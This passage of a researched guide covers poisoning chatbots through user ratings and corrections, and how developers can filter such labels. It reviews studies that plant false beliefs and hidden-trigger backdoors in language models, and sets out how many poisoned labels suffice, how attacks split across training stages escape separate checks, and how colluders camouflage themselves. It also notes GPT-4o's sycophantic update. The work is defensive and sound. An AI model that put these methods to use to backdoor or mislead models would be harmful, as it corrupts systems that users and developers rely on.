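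In one experiment, Hillel and colleagues tried to teach a model that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in the African jungle. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The model was tested by having it choose between a statement that treated the wag as real and one that said it wasn't. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the target question ("What is a wag?") in the poisoned prompts. The figure was 97% when the attacker had direct access to the training data and could pair the false answer with the plain question.

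The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the attack. However, a model choosing at random between two options would score 50%, so the weaker version of the attack removed the model's preference for the truth without giving it a clear preference for the falsehood.

The other experiments used more realistic subjects. With 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, the model chose fake financial news, such as an invented fall in the stock market, 80.7% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, it did so 73% of the time. Before the poisoning, the rate was 34%, which Hillel and colleagues attribute to the tendency of small models to make things up when a financial question is vague. They also taught the model to write code that skips the check on a website's security certificate. It chose the insecure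 version in 53% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests.

### Limits of the upvoting experiments

Outside code, the attack was much weaker on open-ended questions, which are mostly what ordinary users ask. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% poisoned. When asked open-ended questions about the invented animal or the news stories, the model went back to what it would have answered before. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

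Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a pattern the model already produces, such as one of two familiar ways to write a line of code, is easier than making it contradict a fact it has learned. The form of the test may also matter, because a multiple-choice question puts the true and false statements side by side, as the attack prompts did. The model may have learned which of two statements to pick without learning to produce the false one unprompted.

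The attack was also much weaker under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies. Hillel and colleagues call the effects "comparable" to those under KTO, but report 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. They don't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model. Either way, it is far below 51% or 65%, and a final rate of 11% would be only six points above the starting rate under KTO. The result suggests the attack doesn't depend entirely on KTO, but doesn't show that it is similarly dangerous under both methods.

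All the trained models had about 7 billion parameters, and no real users took part. The researchers used a program to assemble the ratings from prepared answers, and checked separately that models would give such answers when asked. They trained the chatbot directly on the ratings, without reward models like Meta's. Commercial developers may also have filters that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test.

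The attacker is described as a single user. On a real service, 200 upvotes from one account for the same false answer would be fairly easy to notice. Two upvotes from each of a hundred accounts would be harder to notice, so coordination makes the attack more practical even if it doesn't make each label more powerful.

### Hidden triggers

Most earlier experiments gave attackers more control and tested whether they could plant a hidden trigger. Rando and Tramèr started with a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two replies. In some comparisons, they added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful reply was marked as better.

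A small share of poisoned comparisons was enough to mislead the reward model. Without poisoning, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the safer reply higher about 73% of the time, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) lowered that rate to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the rate was 74.5%, so a test on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the poisoning.

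The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. In the final training stage, the attacker can no longer label anything, and the chatbot has to produce a harmful reply before the reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison about 5% of the comparisons for the trigger to work reliably in the finished chatbot. At 3%, it worked if they attacked only one harmful topic, such as murder, or ran the final stage twice. They considered 5% probably impractical for a real attacker, and suggested that this kind of training tolerates false labels because honest annotators often disagree anyway.

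Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, ran a similar attack on chatbots trained with DPO, using the same dataset. When they chose comparisons at random, they also needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data. They then trained a model on clean data, found the comparisons on which it agreed most strongly with the honest annotators, and poisoned those. Poisoning 0.5% of the data this way gave a harmfulness score of 3.42, on a scale from 1 to 5, after five passes through the data. This was about the same as poisoning 4% at random.

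An ordinary user of a closed chatbot would struggle to make this selection, since it requires a model trained on the clean data. A substitute model might not help much. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three models, and the best comparisons to poison for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of the top 0.5%.

They found it far harder to make a chatbot more harmful in general, without any trigger. Even with carefully selected comparisons, they had to poison about 25% of the data, which had roughly the same effect as poisoning 50% at random. The 300 people in the drinking-water example would have to submit about 33,000 ratings a week, or 111 each, to supply a quarter of that service's ratings.

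### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In all these experiments, the researchers reported the attack as a percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of hidden-trigger attacks depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their percentage, so a larger training set does not make these attacks much harder.

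Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

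These attackers wrote whole documents, which users can't do with a thumbs-up button. A second experiment is closer to the user corrections that a "teach the bot" function collects. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

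In another test, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether triggers planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards.

### Attackers at more than one stage

A group can spread its labels across more than one stage of training. Its members could submit typed corrections for fine-tuning and also rate replies for preference tuning. Sanderson and colleagues tested this combination on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on written examples, then tuned it on preferences, with the same hidden trigger in both sets of data.

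Poisoning only the written examples produced a trigger that worked after the first stage, but clean preference tuning reduced its success to almost zero. The backdoor was still there, however, and a small amount of poison in the second stage could bring it back. The following results are for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with DPO as the second stage.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
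|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The percentages in the second and third rows refer to datasets of very different sizes, although Sanderson and colleagues present the rows as two ways to allocate the same total of 1.5%. There were 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22 of them. If the preference data were the full set of about 42,500 comparisons, 1% is about 425 and 1.5% about 640. The split attack therefore used fewer labels, roughly 450 against 640, and was slightly more successful.

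When the second stage used a reward model and reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect on its own. Also poisoning 2% of the refusal examples made the attack work on the larger models, though the smallest resisted it. This partly conflicts with Rando and Tramèr, who found that 5% was enough. Their experiments included the poisoned examples in the earlier fine-tuning stage, but they state that the attack also works when the data for that stage are clean. The disagreement is unresolved because the studies used different models and triggers.

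In a further test, Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers who didn't know about each other and used different triggers. Each trigger had its own effect, if any, and when a prompt contained both, the one planted later dominated. Attackers who want to reinforce one another across stages therefore have to agree on a trigger. A developer who checks corrections and ratings separately could find each set of data harmless and still train a chatbot with a working backdoor.

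### Count or share

The number of malicious labels seems to matter most when the honest data don't cover the behaviour under attack, and their share of the data matters when the honest data contradict that behaviour. The evidence for this is partly mathematical.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed a simplified form of DPO in which a reply's score is a weighted sum of numerical features. Their attacker flips existing labels to make training produce a particular target model. Let g be the gradient of the honest training loss at that target, which measures how strongly the honest labels would push the model away from it. In this simplified form, each flipped label adds a fixed push of size at most 2β, where β is a training setting. The flipped labels have to cancel g, so the attacker needs at least

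k ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

of them. If β is 0.1 and ‖g‖ is 100, that is at least 500 labels. The real number could be much higher, because the pushes must also point in the right direction, and for some targets no set of flips will work.

The gradient g sums the contributions of all the honest comparisons. At the honestly trained model, these contributions cancel out, apart from a small term that keeps the model near its starting point. Moving to the attacker's target changes a comparison's contribution only if the target model scores that pair of replies differently. In the simplified model, each honest rating that contradicts a false claim about a town's water therefore makes the claim harder to plant, but a million honest ratings of recipes do not, as long as the two subjects share no features.

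This would explain why Souly and colleagues found that count mattered. Almost all the clean examples they added were harmless instructions, and none contained the trigger, so nothing in them trained the model to unlearn it. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their fake-news results, where the clean data came from a general collection of preferences. Neither group tested what happens as the number of honest answers to the same question grows, which is the most useful remaining experiment for a service trying to protect a topic from a false claim.

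There is also evidence that the share of false labels matters more than their number. Yang and colleagues report a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues (2025) that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. That makes sense if honest comparisons throughout the data count against the attacker's target, because doubling the data then doubles what the attacker has to outweigh. Rando and Tramèr also concluded that share matters more than number, because two rounds of training with 3% poison worked less well than one round with 5%. But they compared showing the model the same false labels twice with giving it more of them. Unlike Souly and colleagues, they didn't keep the number of false labels fixed while increasing the clean data.

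The table gives both figures for the main attacks. Where the papers report only a percentage, the count is calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Experiment | Goal | Poisoned examples | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues, KTO | Fake news, in a multiple-choice test | 100 | 1% |
| Hillel and colleagues, KTO | False claim about an invented animal, in a multiple-choice test | 200 | 10% |
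| Rando and Tramèr, reward model only | Hidden trigger | 212 | 0.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr, finished chatbot | Hidden trigger | about 2,100 | 5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected examples | Hidden trigger | about 210 | 0.5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected examples | General harm | about 10,600 | 25% |
| Souly and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter model | Hidden trigger | 250 | 0.00016% |

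For the 300 people in the drinking-water example, whether an attack looks feasible can depend on whether malicious ratings are measured by count or by share. If the group wanted to plant a hidden trigger, their 3,000 ratings would exceed the 2,100 or so that Rando and Tramèr needed, but would make up only 2.9% of the total, short of the 5%. A weekly cap of two ratings per account would limit the group to 600 a week, but they would still supply 2,400 if the developer trains on a month of feedback at a time.

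For a false claim about the water, the defender should look first at the group's 94% share of the ratings on that topic, since the 200 honest ratings there are the only ones likely to contradict the claim. The group's labels also outnumber those in the wag experiment, with or without the cap. The attack could still fail, because the wag experiment hardly affected open-ended answers and involved no reward model, but the 99,800 honest ratings on other subjects are poor grounds for confidence.

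## Deciding which user inputs may become labels

A group can supply 94% of the ratings on a topic only if the developer accepts ratings on it from anyone. Before filtering out suspicious users, the developer decides which kinds of input to use for training, how soon, and from whom. Each restriction makes an attack harder, but it also discards or delays labels from honest people.

The fullest public evidence comes from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put online in August 2022. Meta published the conversations, the ratings and the results of training on them. But the bot predates ChatGPT and was much weaker than today's assistants, and many of its visitors wanted to see what they could make it say.

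### BlenderBot 3 and its users

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot site open to adults in the United States who accepted its terms. Visitors could give each of the bot's messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they chose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from its chatbot's first three and a half months. Thirty-one per cent of users gave at least one rating, and roughly 4% of the bot's messages were rated. On Meta AI, one reply in a thousand receives a heart.

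Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the site's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. They put the share of participants who held adversarial or toxic conversations at about 30%, and at 26% in the conversations they analysed. They admit the cut-off is fairly arbitrary. It also detects offensive language rather than dishonest rating, so a polite user who gave false ratings would count as ordinary.

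The share of hostile users depended partly on how people had heard of the bot. A small advertising trial before the launch produced far fewer adversarial conversations. After the launch, with press and social media coverage, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, Meta and its chief executive. A developer could reasonably hold back feedback from the first weeks after a publicised launch and compare it with later feedback before using it.

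### How far the ratings could be trusted

To check the ratings, Xu and colleagues had three paid crowdworkers judge each of several thousand replies as good or bad, and took the majority verdict. The table gives the share of replies that the majority judged good.

| User's rating | All conversations | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
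| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Users' ratings were informative but unreliable. Crowdworkers approved of almost half the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate. Some of those flags may still have been honest, because people often disagree about whether a reply is good, and the user may have known better than a crowdworker what the conversation needed.

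Rude users sometimes rated replies honestly, but their thumbs-ups were less reliable than other users'. In ordinary conversations, 8.3% of replies with a thumbs-up were bad, compared with 15.2% of unrated replies. In adversarial conversations, the gap was smaller, at 19.1% and 23.4%. Hostile users' complaints were more reliable than their thumbs-ups. When they called a reply off topic or nonsensical, the crowdworkers agreed slightly more often than they did with other users, perhaps because more of the bot's replies in those conversations were bad.

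Excluding everyone who swears at the bot would discard many useful complaints. Being strict about praise from hostile users makes more sense. When Xu and colleagues trained their final model, they discarded thumbs-up examples from users who had sent unsafe messages.

### User text as a model answer or as context

Training the chatbot to imitate what users type is the riskiest choice, because the user then writes the label word for word. When Xu and colleagues added all the users' messages to the training text of a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, the share of its replies that a reward model rated good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. Crowdworkers had judged only 66.3% of the users' messages good, and 45.5% of those in adversarial conversations. Even polite messages may be poor examples, because people don't talk to a chatbot the way they want it to talk to them.

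Imitating users works better when the user and the bot play similar roles. Shuster and colleagues give the example of LIGHT, a text adventure in which people and bots both play characters and training on the players' lines brought large improvements.

Typed corrections are more promising because the user writes what the bot should have said. In a separate experiment, Shuster and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to several bots and give different kinds of feedback. One bot, a version of BlenderBot 2, gave good replies 33.2% of the time. Training on thumbs ratings raised this to 36.1% or 37.8%, depending on the method, and training on corrected replies raised it to 40.3%. Training on corrections to the step that went wrong, such as a badly chosen web search, raised it to 42.0%. However, the crowdworkers were paid and trying to help, whereas malicious users could also type into a text box on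 a public service.

A developer can instead treat the user's text as context. A model reads the complaint and writes a new answer, and the developer trains on that answer. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a version in which a model turns users' replies into rules for revising the original answer, ignoring small talk and new questions. This keeps users' insults and odd phrasing out of the training text, but not necessarily their false claims. A reply such as "You forgot to say that the town's water is unsafe" is on topic and easy to turn into a rule, so someone still has to check the claim against a source that users can't edit.

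Much sincere feedback shouldn't become a general label. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a model decide whether complaints in real conversations applied to everyone who asked the same question, and it decided that only 47.9% did. A human reviewer found 86.1% of a sample of its decisions correct. Complaints that don't apply to everyone could still help the bot respond to the users who made them, and a false complaint used this way would do little harm to anyone else.

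### Using ratings directly or relabelling the replies

A developer can train the chatbot directly on users' ratings or relabel the replies first. To relabel them, the developer uses a reward model to mark every stored reply as good or bad, including the great majority that nobody rated, and then trains the chatbot on those marks. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 3-billion-parameter model. In the table, each version from the third row down was trained on the public dialogue data plus one kind of BlenderBot 3 data.

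| Training data | Replies the reward model judged good | Word overlap with experts' replies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| With public dialogue data | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the bot's replies | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Users' ratings, used directly | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Labels from a reward model trained only on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
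| Labels from the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

The full reward model had learned from crowdworkers' judgements and existing safety datasets as well as users' ratings. It also produced the scores in the middle column, so it scored a chatbot trained on its own labels. Some of the rise to 90.4% may only show that the chatbot learned to get high scores from that model.

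The last column is a more independent check because members of the research lab wrote the replies used for comparison. By that measure, using the ratings directly made the chatbot worse, while relabelling still improved it.

Xu and colleagues also tested the full-size bot on people. After three rounds of relabelling and training, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Crowdworkers had also helped train the reward model, so their judgments may have tended to match its scores. Visitors to the public site, a more independent audience, gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new bot's replies and 2.12% of the old one's. That result comes from fewer than a thousand conversations.

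Relabelling didn't make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the relabelled 3-billion-parameter model gave safe replies 59.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had marked some unsafe replies as good.

Relabelling helps a defender because no single rating decides how the chatbot treats a reply. That protection fails if a group submits enough false ratings to mislead the reward model. A reward model trained only on users' ratings produced most of the improvement in the middle column and would be cheap to build, but its training data would contain no paid judgements to counter a group's false ratings.

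### When a model rejects a good correction

Relabelling can also discard what honest users know and the model doesn't. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by asking two language models to improve faulty answers, with and without a user's complaint. The researchers introduced some of the faults deliberately, and others came from real conversations.

On the real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% of the time with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it 26% and 53% of the time. The researchers then took the cases in which only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 34% of the Gemini 3 Flash cases and 54% of the Qwen3-8B cases.

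The judge seems to have had trouble recognising corrections that a similar model couldn't have made alone. In another test on deliberate errors, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers written by the smaller model. It picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% when it needed the complaint. A developer who lets a model approve every label may therefore lose some of the most valuable ones.

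This doesn't show that users' corrections are safe to trust. In the real conversations, an answer counted as fixed if it did what the complaint asked, so a model that adopted a false correction would also have succeeded. The automatic judgement of whether a real problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised individual answers rather than training a model on the feedback, although they expect the same results in training.

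In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour replies that users had praised and avoid ones they had criticised, with mixed results. The feedback came from two public collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. On WildBench, a set of difficult user questions, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with the WildChat feedback and to 21.3 with the LMSYS feedback. Mistral's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the WildChat feedback but hardly changed with the LMSYS feedback.

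A stronger model wrote new answers for Mistral to imitate. Mistral scored 31.8 on WildBench when those answers took account of user complaints in WildChat, and 56.2 when the stronger model just answered randomly chosen prompts. On an easier test, Mistral did better with the answers based on complaints.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame earlier disappointing results like these on automatic judges that miss real corrections. That may partly explain them, since a language model graded both tests. To settle the question, someone would have to train a model on real feedback and have people with the relevant knowledge check its answers.

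### Users or paid annotators

Users' feedback comes from the situations the chatbot has to handle, and it costs the developer little. Existing public dialogue data did not improve BlenderBot, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the data was too unlike the site's conversations. Feedback is also plentiful if the developer counts ordinary remarks such as "that's wrong". Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in long conversations. But extracting it automatically introduces more errors. When they had a model sort messages into praise, complaint or neither, it was right only 55% of the time.

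Paid annotation gives fewer but cleaner labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 ratings from users, and it agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test replies, or 82.0% after they removed suspect users' ratings. A model trained on only 22,928 ratings from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and one trained on both sources reached 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because other crowdworkers had labelled the test replies, but the users' ratings were clearly much less useful per rating.

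Xu and colleagues paid people to judge conversations that users had already held. This avoided one objection to paid annotation, that annotators write unrealistic prompts. I think this is the best arrangement for a vulnerable topic, because users supply the questions and people they can't influence supply the labels. It costs more, however, and specialised topics need annotators who can check the facts, since a crowdworker may know nothing about a particular town's water supply.

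Annotators are less suited to judging what makes people enjoy a service and come back to it. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly for this reason. New Meta AI users who marked ten percentage points more of the chatbot's replies with a heart on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a developer can accept them as evidence about tone without using them to determine what the chatbot says about medicine.

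### Batches or continuous updates

Meta trained BlenderBot 3 in large batches, so visitors' messages did not change the model immediately. SimSimi, by contrast, made a pupil's insult available to other users without waiting for a training round.

Training in batches gives the developer time to compare labels from different accounts and test the new model before releasing it, and leaves an earlier version to restore if needed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year when an update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI, restoring the earlier version took around 24 hours, during which the company limited the damage by changing the model's standing instructions.

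Waiting also helps when people's first reactions are misleading. In its first report on that episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time.

Batches that cover a longer period dilute a short campaign. Suppose honest users give 200 ratings a week on a topic, and a group adds 300 in a single week. The group supplies 60% of that week's ratings but only 27% of the ratings in a four-week batch. Longer batches don't help if the group keeps up that rate for all four weeks. They also do little against hidden triggers, whose success can depend on the number of malicious examples rather than their share of the batch.

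Waiting for the next training batch delays the effect of honest corrections, and the chatbot may repeat a known error for weeks. When an error is urgent, the developer can correct it in a lookup table or the model's instructions, where the change is easy to reverse, and update the weights with the next batch.

### Caps, account age and identity

A cap on each account's total ratings barely affects an attack on one topic, which may need only a few ratings from each account. A cap per topic works better, though 300 people with one rating each could still outvote the honest raters in the drinking-water example. The effect of a per-topic cap also depends on how the developer defines a topic. If "health" is one topic, a cap of one rating discards most of what a conscientious user says about it. If every wording of a question is a separate topic, attackers can avoid the cap by rephrasing. Averaging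 an account's ratings on a topic into one vote preserves more information than keeping only the first rating.

Caps become more effective when accounts are expensive. If h honest ratings oppose the group, each account may give c ratings, and an account costs p, then outvoting the honest users costs roughly

p × h / c.

If there are 200 honest ratings and each account can submit only one, an attacker would need 200 accounts to match them. These would cost about $20 at ten cents each, or about $1,000 if an identity check raised the cost of an account to $5. These prices are hypothetical, and some attackers could easily afford $1,000.

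A minimum account age makes attacks harder by forcing attackers to prepare in advance, though they can still open accounts early and wait. The developer can store new users' ratings and include them in a later batch.

Identity checks, such as requiring a phone number or a payment card, make it harder for one person to sign up repeatedly. They also discourage honest people who want to stay anonymous, especially on sensitive subjects, and require the company to hold more personal data. BlenderBot 3's requirement that visitors accept its terms would have done little to stop someone from returning under another name.

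These checks work against Sybil accounts, because one owner has to obtain and maintain every identity, but they don't stop 300 real people who use their own long-established accounts. A reasonable compromise is to let everyone use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and require a verified account only for typed corrections, or for ratings on topics with few honest raters.

### Replies whose wording the user dictated

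Hillel and colleagues simulated an attack that relied on upvotes for a false answer the user had put into the prompt. The developer can block this version by excluding ratings on replies whose wording came from the user. The same rule would exclude praise for a reply produced by "repeat after me".

Real conversation logs give this rule some indirect support. Liu and colleagues found that messages that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS collection, many of these messages were attempts to get around the model's safety training, and users praised the model to encourage it to do harmful tasks. A thumbs-up on such a reply may be sincere, but it mainly shows that the user got what they were trying to extract.

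The simplest way to apply the rule is to check whether the reply's main claim already appears in the user's messages, including earlier turns. An attacker could get past a word-by-word comparison by paraphrasing. A stricter test is to give the model the question alone several times, in fresh sessions. If none of the replies contains the claim, the rating doesn't go into training automatically.

Both tests would also exclude honest ratings. When someone asks for a translation, an edited letter or a summary, most of the content of a good reply should come from the user. The developer can make an exception for these tasks, but an attacker could then present a false claim as a sentence to proofread. The stricter test would also reject a reply that uses a correct fact from the user that the model hadn't already learned. Those replies should go to a paid reviewer, who can check the fact before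 it becomes a label.

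## Estimating reliability when several users judge the same item

Some malicious labels get through even when a developer restricts who may supply them. When several users judge the same item, such as one stored chatbot reply, the developer can compare their answers to estimate how reliable each user is. Most methods for this come from crowdsourcing, in which a company pays many people online to label data.

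A chatbot's reply seldom has more than one rater, so the developer has to create overlapping ratings, for instance by showing a stored reply to several users or by pooling ratings of replies that make the same claim. Where that is impractical, a model's prediction can replace the second rating. Researchers have proved theorems about these methods or tested them on simulated data and on labels from paid workers, usually after adding simulated attackers, but none of the evidence comes from a deployed chatbot.

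### Weighting votes by accuracy

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority voting assumes everyone is equally reliable and that their answers are statistically independent.

Suppose users judge whether a reply is safe or unsafe, and one of them is right with probability p, whichever answer is true. That user votes "unsafe" with probability p if the reply is unsafe, and with probability 1 − p if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the vote therefore multiplies the odds that the reply is unsafe by p / (1 − p), and a vote for "safe" divides the odds by the same amount. If users err independently, the developer can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

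w = log [p / (1 − p)].

A user who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4, so it takes six of the less accurate users to outvote one of the more accurate. Someone who answers at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.2, so once the developer knows this, a "safe" vote from that person is as strong evidence that the reply is unsafe as an "unsafe" vote from a user who is right 90% of the time.

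*Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues, 2016) found the same symmetry in a score based on how hard it is to predict one person's labels from everyone else's. The researchers added simulated annotators to two medical datasets, one of them a set of mammograms that three doctors had labelled. Annotators who flipped the correct label half the time looked least trustworthy, and the score improved equally as the flip rate rose above or fell below half.

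### Users who favour one answer

A single accuracy figure is misleading for users who favour one answer. If 90% of replies are safe, someone who presses "safe" every time without reading is right 90% of the time, but their votes contain no information. A *confusion matrix* avoids this problem by recording how often a user assigns each label to items of each true class. This user labels 100% of safe replies and 100% of unsafe ones "safe", so their vote doesn't change the odds that a reply is safe.

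Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, found that about 30%, 17% and 9% of the workers in three real datasets gave the same label to every item they judged. They also proved that removing all these workers can remove almost all the honest ones, because some honest workers may have seen only items for which that label was correct.

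Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, gave each annotator a spammer score, defining a spammer as someone whose labels are unrelated to the correct ones. Their algorithm repeatedly removes spammers and estimates the correct labels from the remaining annotators. This method finds careless users more readily than malicious ones, because a consistent liar's labels depend closely on the correct ones.

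### The Dawid and Skene model

A developer rarely knows users' confusion matrices in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without knowing the correct answers. Their application was patient records, in which different observers can make different errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every item a provisional answer, usually the majority vote.
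2. Compare each user's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that user's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to class c is proportional to

π(c) × h₁(k₁ | c) × h₂(k₂ | c) × …,

where π(c) is the share of all items in class c, k₁ is the label that user 1 gave, and h₁(k₁ | c) is the entry in user 1's confusion matrix for giving that label to an item of class c. Suppose one user agrees with the provisional answers 95% of the time and two others do so 60% of the time. When the two disagree with the first, majority vote follows them, but after one pass the first user outweighs them both.

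Dawid and Skene described the method as "slow but sure". It does settle on an estimate, but that estimate may be better only than similar ones, not the best overall. The method also needs a fair amount of data, so a developer can learn very little about an account that has rated two replies. With K possible labels, each user's matrix has K² entries, so the number of labels needed from each user grows at least in proportion to K², as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

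The method suits questions that have a correct answer. If users are judging whether a joke is funny, it will treat people with unusual tastes as unreliable.

### Why an honest majority or a trusted set is necessary

Users' labels alone can't reveal whether most people are honest or most are lying. For a question with two answers, the probability of seeing a particular set of votes on one item is

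π × P(votes | unsafe) + (1 − π) × P(votes | safe),

where π is the share of items that are unsafe. Now suppose that every correct answer is the opposite of what the developer believes. The share of unsafe items becomes 1 − π, and each user's accuracy p becomes 1 − p. The two terms in the sum change places, so the total stays the same. A world in which most users are 90% accurate and a world in which they are 10% accurate fit the votes equally well, and collecting more votes doesn't help.

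The Dawid and Skene procedure usually settles on the honest version because it starts from the majority vote, but this assumes an honest majority. Without that assumption, the developer needs outside information, such as a *trusted set*, which is a set of items whose correct labels are known from a source that users can't influence. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) describes a method that includes such "probe" items in the calculation alongside the ordinary ones.

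A few trusted items can be enough to distinguish a usually honest user from one who usually lies. If a user is either 90% or 10% accurate, each correct answer on a trusted item multiplies the odds that the user is honest by nine, so two correct answers raise even odds to 81 to 1. But the trusted items have to look like the others, or attackers can answer them correctly and lie on the rest, as they could with reCAPTCHA's control words.

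An honest majority doesn't guarantee accurate labels. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) reports an experiment with 40 ordinary workers, 5 experts and up to 40 adversaries. The probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, though their results varied more from run to run as the number of adversaries grew. A weighted majority vote did worse than a plain one once adversaries reached about 30%.

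### Five users and one reply

Suppose a reply is unsafe. Two honest users, each right 90% of the time, call it unsafe, but three colluders call it safe, so the majority vote is wrong. If "safe" and "unsafe" were equally likely beforehand, the model's result depends on its estimate of the colluders' reliability.

| How the model treats the colluders | Odds that the reply is unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|
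| Three independent users, accuracy 0.3 | 9 × 9 × (7/3)³, or about 1,029 to 1 | 99.9% unsafe |
| Three independent users, accuracy 0.9 | (9 × 9) / (9 × 9 × 9), or 1 to 9 | 90% safe |
| One source, accuracy 0.9 | (9 × 9) / 9, or 9 to 1 | 90% unsafe |

When colluders have lied on most items, the model estimates that their accuracy is low and treats their votes as evidence for the opposite answer, which helps it reach the right one. If they camouflage themselves by answering most items honestly, their estimated accuracy can reach 0.9, and their false votes can then decide the labels of the items they target.

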